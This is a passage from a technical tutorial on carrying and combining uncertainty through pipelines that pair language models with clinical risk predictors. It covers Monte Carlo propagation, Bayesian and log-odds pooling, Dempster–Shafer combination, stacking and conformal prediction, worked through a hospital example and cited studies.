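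With enough labelled cases, it is often best to train the predictor with the language model's confidence as an input, much as Anderson and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini's ratings. Keeping the language model's probability for every label, instead of only the top label, can also help when studying a whole population. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that doing so can materially affect the precision of a regression that combines the model's labels with some human ones.

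A predictor trained this way depends on one particular language model. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that language models disagree with one another and that each generally has its own pattern of errors. Two models with the same overall accuracy could miss infections in different patients, so replacing one with the other would change what "infection: yes" indicates about a patient. The hospital would have to retrain the predictor, or at least recalibrate its output.

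### Simulating many uncertain inputs

Averaging by hand becomes impractical when the language model extracts many features. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, and a numerical feature such as the number of days since surgery has many possible values. Monte Carlo propagation replaces the full sum with random draws:

1. Draw a value for every uncertain feature from its recalibrated distribution.
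2. If the predictor is an ensemble, pick one member at random.
3. Run it on the drawn values and record the risk.
4. Repeat many times, then average the recorded risks.

In the infection example, about 90% of the draws give 0.40 and the rest give 0.10. Their standard deviation is 0.09, so the average of n draws has a typical error of 0.09/√n, which is 0.009 for 100 draws and 0.003 for 1,000. Each draw needs another run of the predictor, which takes little compute, but no extra call to the language model.

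The spread of the draws also indicates whether checking the notes would help. If the risk varies a lot across the drawn features but little between ensemble members, having a person check the notes could remove most of the uncertainty. Checking will not help much if the members disagree when given the same features.

The draws have to preserve the relationships between features. Drawing "infection" and "on antibiotics" separately would produce too many patients with only one of them. One solution is to sample several answers from the language model, each containing all the features extracted from the notes, and then draw whole answers. The hospital would still need to check that these answers occur at the right rates.

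Several predictors can also have related errors, especially if they were trained on data from the same patients. Du (2025), in *System-Level Uncertainty Quantification with Multiple Machine Learning Models*, shows how to simulate such predictors together with uncertain inputs. The method applies the probability integral transform to each predictor's forecast and uses a function called a copula to describe how the results vary together. It then expresses the related errors in terms of independent normal variables, which are easy to sample.

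Suppose one predictor forecasts a blood lactate of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another forecasts a blood pressure of 100 with a standard deviation of 10. Their errors have a correlation of −0.6, so blood pressure tends to be lower than forecast when lactate is higher. With independent standard normal draws u₁ and u₂,

lactate = 2.0 + 0.5u₁

blood pressure = 100 + 10 × (−0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂)

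The probability that lactate exceeds 2.5 and blood pressure is below 90 is about 7%. Treating the errors as independent would give 2.5%, so the hospital would underestimate how often both conditions occur in the same patient.

Du's paper is theoretical and contains no experiments. Its general method assumes the transformed errors are jointly normal, which may not hold even if each is normal by itself. Real errors may be almost unrelated most of the time but become large together in very sick patients. Du warns that plain Monte Carlo is inefficient for joint probabilities between one in a million and one in a billion, but this matters less for a hospital dealing with events that affect a few per cent of patients.

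### Following uncertainty through several steps

Some pipelines have more than two steps. For example, the language model might plan which notes to search, judge whether the results are sufficient, and then write an answer. A Bayesian network can represent such a pipeline as a diagram in which each step's probability of success depends on the steps leading into it. The joint probability is the product of these conditional probabilities, so it can account for dependence between steps, which multiplying their unconditional probabilities would ignore.

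Donaldson, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines*, built a network for a planner, an evaluator and a generator that answered questions using Wikipedia. The uncertainty score for the planner and evaluator was how much resampled outputs differed in meaning from the output used. The generator's score was P(True). In the network, a run succeeded only if all three steps succeeded.

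This rule brings back the original problem. If the steps are independent, it multiplies their confidences, so three steps at 0.8 give 0.51. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, the network greatly overestimated the chance of failure, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.48 and 0.49 for the two models tested. The ECE was lower on the harder HotpotQA questions, at 0.14 and 0.11, but low probabilities fit better when more answers are wrong.

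Donaldson and colleagues suggest learning how much each failed step matters. In the hospital's table of 1,000 patients, the predictor was right for 44% of the patients whose extraction was wrong. A network that included this figure would give 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.80, which is correct. The all-or-nothing rule sets the 0.44 to zero.

*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also learns the effect from data. Its method, IE-Prop, estimates a component's risk of error from that component's own uncertainty scores and the risk passed on by the previous component. It learns both parts together from labelled outputs, so the effect of a risky input can vary from case to case.

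UProp, a method from Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, needs no labels. It splits the uncertainty of each step into a part that arises in the step itself and a part inherited from earlier steps. For two steps,

H(y₂ | x) = H(y₂ | y₁, x) + I(y₂; y₁ | x)

The second term is the mutual information between the two outputs, which measures how much knowing the first reduces uncertainty about the second. In the earlier example of a predictor followed by a language model, the exact entropy of 0.78 bits consists of 0.29 bits from the language model and 0.49 bits from the predictor.

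An exact calculation for a long pipeline would require exploring every path the language model might take. UProp instead samples ten complete runs. At each step, it generates ten possible outputs and continues the run from one of them. It estimates the inherited uncertainty by measuring how much the chosen output at each earlier step differed from the alternatives.

After the terms cancel, this approximation's estimate for a pair of steps depends only on the spread of the earlier outputs. If the language model's earlier outputs varied in a detail that had no effect on the later ones, the true mutual information would be zero, but UProp would still count that variation as inherited uncertainty.

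The inherited part was nevertheless useful in tests. On tasks that five models carried out on a Linux computer, UProp averaged an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.75 for the best method that averaged each step's uncertainty. Leaving out the inherited part lowered the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.07. On StrategyQA, UProp averaged 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best alternative.

Donaldson and colleagues compared their network's AUROC with the figures published for UProp:

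| Questions and model | Generator's score alone | Bayesian network | UProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The network used 200 questions from each set, and the UProp figures came from separate runs, so the two are only roughly comparable. The comparison with the generator's own score is fairer. Adding the earlier steps' scores improved the ranking slightly on HotpotQA but worsened it on StrategyQA, where the planner's and evaluator's scores ranked answers worse than chance. The hospital should therefore measure the AUROC of each step's score before adding it to a network.

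### What to pass on

Programs often pass on only the answer, without its uncertainty, because the next component expects a word or a number in a fixed format. A doubtful choice can then look reliable. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "confidence laundering". In its tests of several models, every model was less overconfident when the input included an uncertainty signal.

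A single score helps, but it doesn't show what the alternatives were or what made the first component's answer uncertain. A confidence of 0.6 in "new confusion" could mean that the notes contradict each other or that they barely mention the patient's mental state. This matters when more evidence arrives and the next component has to either keep or change the answer.

The same group developed a method for this problem, described by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*. It passes on a list of candidate answers, each with a probability and a compressed version of the language model's internal activations. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network updates the probability of each candidate i:

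new probability ∝ [(1 − α)bᵢ + αpᵢ] × exp(ρᵢ)

Here bᵢ is the inherited probability, pᵢ is the probability based on the new evidence, α is the weight given to that evidence, and ρᵢ is a learned correction for the candidate (not a correlation). Suppose the inherited probabilities are 0.6 for "confused", 0.3 for "drowsy" and 0.1 for "no change", and the probabilities based on a later note are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. With equal weights and no correction, the new probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, so the answer changes from "confused" to "drowsy".

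The tests ran two open models, each with seven to eight billion parameters, on four sets of questions. LProp had a higher AUROC than UProp in all eight combinations of model and question set, with a range of 0.62 to 0.85 compared with 0.45 to 0.65. It also used 71% fewer tokens on average, because it did not sample whole runs repeatedly. However, the comparison favoured LProp, which trained on 512 to 4,096 labelled questions for each combination, while UProp does not learn from labels.

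A separate test with Qwen3-8B measured how useful each kind of message is. The first component answered from part of the evidence, and a second revised the answer as more evidence arrived. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Question set | Questions | First answer | After passing probabilities only | After passing a text summary | After passing everything in LProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
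| BoolQ | 1,000 | 709 | 781 | 825 | 840 |
| StrategyQA | 480 | 313 | 320 | 352 | 361 |
| MMLU mathematics | 314 | 281 | 282 | 285 | 287 |
| HotpotQA | 512 | 245 | 242 | 254 | 263 |

Passing only the probabilities gave the fewest correct answers of the three, even though it included a probability for every candidate rather than a single score. On HotpotQA, the final answers were slightly worse than the first ones. A 128-token text summary achieved most of LProp's improvement on BoolQ and StrategyQA, and half of it on HotpotQA.

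The text summary is more practical for most hospitals. Like a probe, LProp needs the model's activations, and its trained parts may need refitting when the model changes. It also cannot recover an answer missing from the original list of candidates. A text summary works with any language model, though a tabular predictor needs the probabilities as numbers instead.

The message should also state what its probability refers to. Xia and colleagues, in their survey of uncertainty propagation, recommend recording whose uncertainty a signal expresses and how the next component will use it, as well as the signal itself. For the infection example, the hospital's language model could pass on a record like this:

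| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Feature | Infection present |
| Probabilities | Yes 0.90, no 0.10 |
| What they refer to | The patient's condition, not the wording of the notes |
| Source | Language model, recalibrated against confirmed infections |
| Evidence | Nurse's note at 02:00 reports fever and a red wound; no culture result yet |
| Use | Average the predictor's risk over both values |

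## Merging two estimates of the same outcome

In a parallel arrangement, the predictor estimates a patient's risk from the measurements, the language model estimates the same risk from the notes, and the pipeline combines the two estimates into one. Suppose that 10% of patients on a ward deteriorate within 24 hours, and that for one patient the predictor gives a risk of 0.30 and the language model gives 0.40. The hospital has already recalibrated both components, so each estimate is right on average for the evidence behind it. The merged risk can still range from 0.22 to 0.72, depending on the rule used to combine them.

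### Averages and products

The plain average, also called linear pooling, is 0.35.

Log-odds pooling averages the log-odds instead. They are −0.85 for the predictor and −0.41 for the language model, and their average is −0.63, which again gives a risk of 0.35. The two rules differ more when one component gives a very low risk. For estimates of 0.01 and 0.40, the plain average is 0.205 and log-odds pooling gives 0.076. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites evidence that log-odds pooling typically does better on real forecasts, perhaps because it gives very low probabilities more influence. This extra influence is a drawback if the low estimate comes from a language model that overlooked a note.

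Bayesian odds updating starts from the base rate and multiplies in a likelihood ratio for each component. The base-rate odds are 1/9. The predictor's odds of 3/7 are 3.86 times as high, and the language model's odds of 2/3 are 6 times as high, so

merged odds = 1/9 × 3.86 × 6 = 2.57

which is a risk of 0.72. Multiplying the two components' odds and dividing by the base-rate odds gives the same result.

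Without division by the base-rate odds, the combined odds are 3/7 × 2/3 = 2/7, a risk of 0.22. Both estimates already include the 10% base rate, so this product counts it twice. The result is lower than either estimate, even though both are above the base rate. A test on equal numbers of positive and negative cases would not reveal the mistake, because the base-rate odds are then 1 and dividing by them changes nothing.

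### Evidence that overlaps

The merged risk of 0.72 is right only if the two components' evidence is independent given the outcome. Suppose the patient has a fever with a likelihood ratio of 3, recorded in both the vital signs and a nurse's note. Both estimates include the fever, so Bayesian updating counts it twice. Dividing the merged odds by 3 removes one copy and lowers the risk to 0.46. If the notes mention everything the predictor used, the hospital should instead divide by the predictor's whole likelihood ratio of 3.86. The merged risk is then 0.40, the same as the language model's own estimate.

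If two components had the same evidence but estimated the risk at 0.30 and 0.40, the gap would come from modelling errors, since perfect use of that evidence would give the same risk. Averaging partly cancels such errors, so 0.35 would be a sensible estimate.

One formula covers all these cases. With L₀, L₁ and L₂ as the log-odds of the base rate, the predictor's risk and the language model's risk,

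merged log-odds = L₀ + w₁(L₁ − L₀) + w₂(L₂ − L₀)

| Predictor's weight w₁ | Language model's weight w₂ | Merged risk | When the weights are suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.72 | The evidence is independent |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.54 | The evidence partly overlaps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | Both used the same evidence but made different errors |
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | The notes contain everything the predictor used |

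When two estimates are merged by a weighted sum of their log-odds, new evidence that reaches both is counted once only if the weights sum to one. For example, if a blood test doubles the odds in both estimates, weights of 0.5 each correctly double the merged odds, but weights of 1 each quadruple them. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) calls a pool "externally Bayesian" if updating the estimates before pooling gives the same answer as updating the pooled estimate, and shows that log-odds pools have this property when their weights sum to one.

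*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) derives the general rule for k forecasters with separate evidence, which subtracts the base rate k − 1 times. Averaging leaves the result too close to the base rate, because every forecast already contains it. The average should therefore be moved away from the base rate. In the hospital, where the base rate is 0.10, this raises the average of 0.35. Some older methods move the average away from 0.5 instead, which would lower it. Evidence that the forecasters share reduces the correction and can reverse it. Lichtendahl and colleagues note that models often pick up similar features from their training data.

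Separate evidence does not always justify 0.72 either. In one of their models, the evidence is how often an event happens in a group. Suppose both components start with the same knowledge, equivalent to records of ten patients, one of whom deteriorated. The predictor's records add ten similar patients, of whom five deteriorated, which gives 6/20 = 0.30. The language model's records add ten others, of whom seven deteriorated, which gives 8/20 = 0.40. Combining all the records gives 13/30 = 0.43. More records make the group's rate more precise, but they don't distinguish this patient from the rest of the group. Because a high lactate and a note about confusion do distinguish the patient, 0.72 is more plausible for the hospital.

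### Learning the weights from outcomes

Nobody knows the exact overlap between a set of measurements and a set of notes. Stacking avoids the question by fitting the weights to labelled patients, usually with a logistic regression:

merged risk = σ(b + w₁L₁ + w₂L₂)

If the fit gives b = 0.66, w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.5, the patient's merged risk is 0.45. Stacking can also correct poor calibration in the inputs, since it fits the merged risk directly to outcomes.

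As with recalibration, the labelled patients must not have been used to train the predictor, or the regression would give the predictor's estimate too much weight. The fit also needs enough patients who deteriorated, and with a 10% base rate, 500 patients include only about 50. If the two estimates rise and fall together, many pairs of weights fit almost equally well, and the regression may produce an odd pair, such as 1.5 and −0.5. Restricting the weights to positive values prevents this.

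Stacking cannot help much if its inputs contain mostly the same information. In *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) merged three predictors that all used the same measurements and notes to forecast next-day discharge after spine surgery. The best single predictor had an AUROC of 0.93 and a Brier score of 0.08. Averaging gave 0.91 and 0.08, and stacking gave 0.90 and 0.10. Stacking identified more of the discharges than averaging (84% against 71%), but its probabilities were less accurate, so a stacked output needs its own calibration check.

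A language model can also do the merging. Takizawa, Kabayama and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Heterogeneous Echocardiography AI Outputs in Language Space*, merged the outputs of several heart-ultrasound models for 859 examinations. They scored each method by its average F1 over four heart findings, where F1 balances missed findings against false alarms. A small language model trained for the task scored 0.690, stacking with boosted trees scored 0.688, and GPT-5.5 without such training scored 0.608. A fixed rule, which reported a finding if any of the report models did, scored higher than all three, at 0.703. The hospital should therefore include a simple rule in any comparison.

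### Dempster–Shafer combination

Dempster–Shafer theory lets a source assign part of its belief to "I don't know". The source divides a total mass of 1 among "will deteriorate", "will not" and "either", where "either" means "I don't know". To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and adds the product to whatever the two answers have in common. For example, the product of "will deteriorate" and "either" counts towards "will deteriorate". The rule discards the products of contradictory answers and rescales the rest to sum to 1.

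Suppose each component reserves 0.25 for "either" and divides the remaining 0.75 according to its estimate.

| | Will deteriorate | Will not | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor (0.30) | 0.225 | 0.525 | 0.25 |
| Language model (0.40) | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.25 |
| Combined | 0.268 | 0.648 | 0.084 |

Splitting what remains on "either" equally between the two outcomes gives a risk of 0.31. If neither estimate reserves anything for "either", the risk is 0.22, the same as multiplying the odds without the base rate. Dempster's rule uses no base rate unless someone supplies one, so it treats two risks below 0.5 as agreement that the patient will not deteriorate. The effect grows quickly with the number of sources. Twenty sources that each give 0.40, four times the base rate, combine to a risk below 0.01.

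The rule can work with two sources if the masses are learned from outcomes. In *Towards accurate and reliable ICU outcome prediction*, Ruan, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained one network on structured records and another on notes from the first 24 hours in intensive care. Each network compares a patient with 20 learned reference points and assigns more mass to "either" when the patient is far from all of them. For predicting death, the combined system improved AUROC by 1.3% and lowered the Brier score by 27% relative to the best existing method. Training adjusted the masses so that the final probability fit the outcomes, whereas the 0.25 in the example is fixed.

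### A test on human rights judgments

Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, tested several of these rules on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Each rule was used to predict from the facts of a case whether the court found at least one violation, which it did in 89.8% of the cases. A typical case has 20 to 25 paragraphs of facts. A "reader" scored each paragraph from 0 to 1 for how strongly it suggested a violation, and a merging rule combined the scores into one probability.

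Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 read a sample of 200 cases, half of them with violations, and also gave each case an overall probability. For comparison, a third reader was a logistic regression on word frequencies, trained on 9,000 other cases. "Fusion" in the table means a combination of rules that included Bayesian odds updating and Dempster–Shafer.

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, overall probability | 0.830 | 0.158 |
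| Claude Opus 4.8, paragraph scores with fusion | 0.816 | 0.457 |
| GPT-5.5, overall probability | 0.851 | 0.205 |
| GPT-5.5, paragraph scores with fusion | 0.783 | 0.463 |
| Word frequencies with fusion | 0.831 | Not listed |
| Word frequencies, plain average | 0.837 | Not listed |

Fusion did not improve the ranking, and it more than doubled the language models' calibration error. Averaging their paragraph scores kept the error at 0.160 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.125 for GPT-5.5. On all 1,000 cases with the word-frequency reader, the average had an AUROC of 0.834, while Dempster–Shafer had 0.541, close to chance. The few definite answers that Dempster–Shafer led to were wrong about three quarters of the time.

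The formula in Saka's paper divides each paragraph's odds by the base-rate odds of 8.8, so any paragraph with a score below 0.898 counts as evidence against a violation. This division lowers the probability of the majority class, "violation", whereas Saka attributes the calibration damage to the 89.8% base rate raising it.

In one of the paper's worked cases, a court had rejected a man's paternity claim as too late without considering his reasons or the child's interests, and the human rights court found a violation. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the nine paragraphs scores of 0.56, 0.58, 0.70 (twice), 0.81, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.97 (twice). All nine scores favour a violation, but five are below the base rate of 0.898 and therefore lower the merged probability. The score of 0.56 alone divides the odds of a violation by about seven. The merged probability is 0.121, while the plain average is 0.791 and the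 model's overall probability is 0.70. With a base rate of 0.5, the same formula would have given more than 0.999.

Results on the full set point the same way. The undamped product gave 96% of the cases a violation probability of exactly 0.000, although about 90% of them were violations. (The paper also lists an AUROC of 0.817 and a Brier score of 0.222 for Bayesian odds on this set. Those figures must come from another version of the calculation, because so many zeros would push the Brier score above 0.85.)

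Reducing every paragraph's weight corrects much of the error. For K paragraphs, Saka multiplies each log likelihood ratio by 1/√K, which raises the paternity case from 0.121 to 0.688. For the hospital's two components, this rule would set both weights to 0.71 and give a merged risk of 0.51.

The study merged many scores from one reader, whereas the hospital merges one estimate from each of two components. It also never combined the word-frequency reader with a language model. The failures it found should be milder in the hospital, where fewer estimates are merged. If the hospital used a base rate of 0.20 instead of 0.10, Bayesian updating would give 0.53 instead of 0.72, because the merged odds would be too low by a factor of 2.25. With nine estimates, the same mistake would make them too low by a factor of about 650. Paragraphs from one case also describe the same events, so they probably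 overlap more than measurements and notes do. The results are strong evidence against multiplying long chains of scores, but they don't establish how to merge two components.

### Fewer automatic decisions

Saka finds that the benefit of fusion lies in choosing which cases to decide automatically. The test used conformal prediction, which turns scores into sets of possible answers with a chosen error rate. The system decided a case if its set contained only one answer and otherwise sent it to a person. The fusion in this test did not include Dempster–Shafer.

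| Method | Decided automatically | Decided automatically and wrong (share of all cases) | Error rate among automatic decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 50.6% | 7.3% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with fusion | 21.5% | 4.7% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 59.3% | 7.3% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 with fusion | 21.6% | 4.3% | 20% |

Fusion raised the share of would-be errors sent to a person from about 68% to 87%, and the number of automatic errors fell. Most of this apparent gain in safety came from deciding fewer cases automatically. Fusion cut automatic decisions by more than half, and those that remained were wrong more often.

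Results improved in a tuned version that dropped Dempster–Shafer, shrank the weights, recalibrated the result and set a separate threshold for each answer. On the full set, 96.8% of its automatic decisions were right, compared with 85.9% for an untuned version, but it decided only 14% of cases automatically, down from 29%. Wrong automatic decisions fell from 3.8% to 0.5% of all cases. The tuned version used the word-frequency reader, so the gain did not depend on a language model. It probably did not depend on fusion either, since Saka calls the plain average an equally defensible score. The untuned version was also a weak baseline, because always answering "violation" would have been right in 89.8% of cases. For the rarer answer, "no violation", the tuned version exceeded its error limit in 46% of the random splits.

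### Two components with the same data

Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, had a random forest and Claude Sonnet 5 estimate the risk of default for 2,000 new credit-card clients from the same features. In the records they used, 22% of clients defaulted. The random forest was trained on 24,000 clients, while Claude's prompt contained 12 labelled examples.

| Method | AUROC | Share of defaulters caught |
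|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.719 | 47% |
| Random forest alone | 0.790 | 37% |
| Language model with the forest's output in its prompt | 0.782 | 49% |
| Language model with three predictors' outputs in its prompt | 0.776 | 45% |

Adding the forest's probability and its yes-or-no decision to the prompt made the language model perform almost as well as the forest. The combination caught more defaulters than the forest did at its default threshold, but lowering the forest's threshold would also catch more, without extra computation. A forest that Datta and Prahallad trained with extra weight on defaulters had an F1 of 0.538 on a larger test set, compared with 0.524 for the combination.

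In the reverse direction, a forest received the language model's answer and confidence as extra inputs. AUROC changed by −0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. The language model had based its estimate on features the forest already had. The language model's confidence still had the highest importance score of any input, so a high importance score does not show that an input adds information. The study covers one language model and one dataset, and did not test a language model with text that the forest lacked.

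### Notes that the predictor never saw

The sepsis system that Shashikumar and colleagues built does use such text. They also ran it for six weeks on live data from two emergency departments, without showing staff the alerts. The system and the predictor alone each caught 70.8% of sepsis cases, but 58.2% of the system's alerts were correct, compared with 25.1% of the predictor's. The scoring rule that inflated the earlier results applied here too. The language model's task made a large difference in the earlier data, where asking it directly whether the patient had sepsis caught only 34.4% of cases, while having it extract signs from the notes and combining them with Bayes' rule caught 72.1%.

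*Is Clinical Text Enough?* (El Khettari, Barthet and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the hospital's problem of merging two finished estimates. The study used French notes and 41 structured variables from 2,254 hospital stays for heart failure to predict whether the patient would die within three months of discharge.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best notes-only model | 0.758 |
| Structured variables only | 0.790 |
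| Average of the two probabilities | 0.796 |
| Stacking | 0.838 |

Averaging the two predictions barely improved on using the structured variables alone, while stacking them gained almost 0.05. The notes therefore held information that the variables lacked, but averaging with equal weights lost most of it. The text model was a trained classifier; small general language models that received the notes and variables in a prompt did badly, and one predicted death for every patient.

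The gain from a second source varies a lot between tasks. In *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction*, Ravichandran, Osmandoja and colleagues (2026) wrote patients' measurements out as text, joined them to the notes and trained language models on the result. In predicting death in intensive care, one model had an AUROC of 0.87 from notes, 0.89 from measurements and 0.93 from both. In predicting failure of a transplanted kidney within a year, using both gave 0.90, compared with 0.89 for a boosted-tree predictor already in clinical use. Kidney function over a year may depend mostly on trends that laboratory values already show.

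Notes often repeat the measurements. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn about this duplication in *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction*. In their test of sorting hospital stays into seven diagnosis groups, which gave credit for some closely related diagnoses, accuracy was 89.3% with structured data, 91.3% with notes and 91.8% with both. The hospital could reduce the overlap by asking the language model only about things the predictor has no column for, such as confusion or a relative's concern.

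Notes can also reveal the outcome. Cho and colleagues point out that staff write about plans before carrying them out, so even notes from before the prediction time can show that a discharge is coming. In the hospital, "ICU bed requested" would help the language model score well in a test on old records, but staff write it only after they have recognised the problem. Stacking would then give the notes too much weight for patients whose problems staff have not yet noticed.

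### Letting the data overrule the language model

A language model can also contribute general knowledge about which measurements matter. This could help a new ward with few labelled patients, provided that bad advice does little harm. Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors*, developed a method with this safeguard, called Statsformer. It asks a language model once to score the relevance of each feature, then trains several types of predictor that follow the scores to different degrees. For a linear model, the penalty on using feature j is roughly

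penalty = 1 / (score of feature j)^α

With α = 0, every feature has the same penalty, so the scores have no effect. With α = 1, a feature scored 0.1 has a penalty of 10 and one scored 0.9 has a penalty of 1.1. With α = 2, the first penalty rises to 100. Stacking then weights all the versions by their performance on cases they were not trained on. The candidates always include versions with α = 0, so stacking can put all the weight on versions that don't use the language model's scores.

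Zhang and colleagues prove that the final predictor does about as well as the best weighted mix of its candidates, apart from a statistical error that shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. The guarantee is therefore weakest for small datasets, where this error is largest and the language model's advice is most useful to the hospital.

In tests, inverting the scores so that the least relevant features looked the most important kept performance close to that of stacking without any scores. With the real scores, the gap between the AUROC and a perfect 1 shrank by 45% on a leukaemia dataset with 189 cases and 1,000 features, but by only about 3% on bank-marketing and credit datasets with 1,000 cases and at most 20 features. In simulations with 500 cases and 30 features, even perfect scores added almost nothing.

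The hospital can use the same safeguard by including the predictor alone as a candidate when it merges the two estimates. If the language model's estimates do not improve predictions for new patients, their fitted weight should be close to zero.

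## Prediction sets and error guarantees for a component and for the whole pipeline

A merged risk is an estimate and does not limit how often decisions based on it are wrong. Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to turn almost any score into a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. The sets keep this rate even if the score is badly calibrated, although a poor score makes them larger and less useful.

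### Split conformal prediction on nine patients

The usual version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe in four steps:

1. Choose a score that is high when an answer fits the case badly. For a classifier, it can be 1 minus the predicted probability of that answer.
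2. Calculate the score of the true answer for each of n calibration cases.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the allowed miss rate. This is the threshold q.
4. For a new case, put every answer with a score of at most q into the set.

Suppose the hospital has nine calibration patients.

| Predicted risk | Deteriorated | Score of the true outcome |
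|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | No | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | No | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | No | 0.15 |
| 0.20 | No | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | Yes | 0.30 |
| 0.35 | No | 0.35 |
| 0.55 | Yes | 0.45 |
| 0.60 | No | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | Yes | 0.80 |

For 80% coverage, α is 0.2 and the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth smallest score is 0.60, so each set contains every outcome with a predicted probability of at least 0.40. A new patient with a risk of 0.10 gets the set "will not deteriorate", one with 0.70 gets "will deteriorate", and one with 0.45 gets both.

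This works because the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the ten positions when ranked with the nine others, as long as all ten patients come from the same population in no particular order. The probability that it is among the lowest eight is therefore 80%, however good or bad the predictor is. In general, coverage is at least 1 − α, and without tied scores it is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

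The assumption behind this argument is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the cases, including the new one, would not change how probable the data are. Independent patients from one population satisfy it. It fails if the hospital calibrates on one ward and uses the sets on another, or changes the language model's prompt in between. (Weighted versions can allow for some known changes.)

Nine patients are too few for a 95% coverage target. The cutoff would be at position 9.5, rounded up to 10, but there is no tenth score, so the prediction set must include every outcome to guarantee coverage. Ruling out any outcome at this target requires at least 19 calibration cases.

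The 80% coverage is also an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. With nine patients, coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases, which usually give coverage between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%.

### Coverage on average and coverage for each group

Prediction sets can reach the chosen average coverage while always failing for one group. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the sets always contain the truth for group A and never for group B, overall coverage is exactly 90%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee the chosen coverage for every input without assumptions about the data.

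The hospital can guarantee coverage for each of a few groups chosen in advance. As with recalibration, it can treat surgical and medical patients separately, which gives each group its own threshold and guarantee but fewer calibration cases.

The same idea applies to outcomes, where it matters more. If 5% of patients deteriorate, a prediction set that always contains only "will not deteriorate" has 95% coverage but misses every patient who does. Class-conditional conformal prediction prevents this by calibrating a separate threshold for each true outcome.

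With a target of 75%, the ordinary method would still set a threshold of 0.60 from the nine patients. The class-conditional method uses the three who deteriorated to set the threshold for "will deteriorate", which is 0.80, and the other six to set the threshold for "will not", which is 0.60. A set therefore includes "will deteriorate" whenever the risk is at least 0.20. For a new patient with a risk of 0.30, the set contains both outcomes, whereas the ordinary method would include only "will not".

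At a 5% event rate, 1,000 calibration patients include only about 50 who deteriorate, so the true coverage for that outcome can easily be four percentage points above or below the target. Saka's court study had a similar problem with its rarer verdict.

With more than two possible answers, the choice of score also affects how evenly coverage is spread. The simple score tends to give too little coverage on hard cases and too much on easy ones. Adaptive prediction sets instead include answers from the most likely downwards until their probabilities add up to at least a calibrated threshold. If the possible causes of a patient's deterioration have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the threshold is 0.85, the set includes the first three causes because the first two add up to only 0.80.

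### Intervals for numbers

When a model forecasts a number, the score can be the distance between the forecast and the measurement. The interval is then the forecast plus or minus q (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). If q is 0.8 mmol/L, every patient's lactate forecast gets an interval 1.6 mmol/L wide, whether or not the patient is stable.

Conformalised quantile regression keeps the widths different. It starts from the lower and upper quantiles that the predictor has already learned, and the score is how far the measurement lies outside them:

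score = max(lower − y, y − upper)

For an interval from 1.5 to 3.5, a measurement of 4.0 scores 0.5. A measurement of 2.0 scores −0.5 because it is inside the interval, 0.5 from the nearer limit. If q is 0.3, the method extends every new interval by 0.3 at each end. If the learned quantiles were too far apart, q is negative and the method shortens the intervals.

If a predictor outputs a standard deviation σ, the interval can instead be the forecast plus or minus q × σ. Angelopoulos and Bates usually prefer the quantile version, because a standard deviation may have no simple relation to the outcome's quantiles. Neither version guarantees coverage for each patient, so the hospital should still check coverage among the sickest patients separately.

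### Limiting other kinds of error

A set that leaves out the truth is not always the error that matters. Suppose the language model lists signs of deterioration in the notes, each with a confidence, and the pipeline keeps those above a threshold. The hospital may want to limit the share of true signs that the list leaves out. Conformal risk control does this for any loss between 0 and 1 that cannot rise as the list gets longer. It chooses the highest threshold at which the average loss on the calibration notes is at most

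α − (1 − α)/n

With a limit of 10%, the average loss on the notes must be at most 9.91% if there are 1,000 notes and 9.1% if there are 100. The limit applies to the average over notes, so the pipeline could miss every sign in one note out of ten and none in the others.
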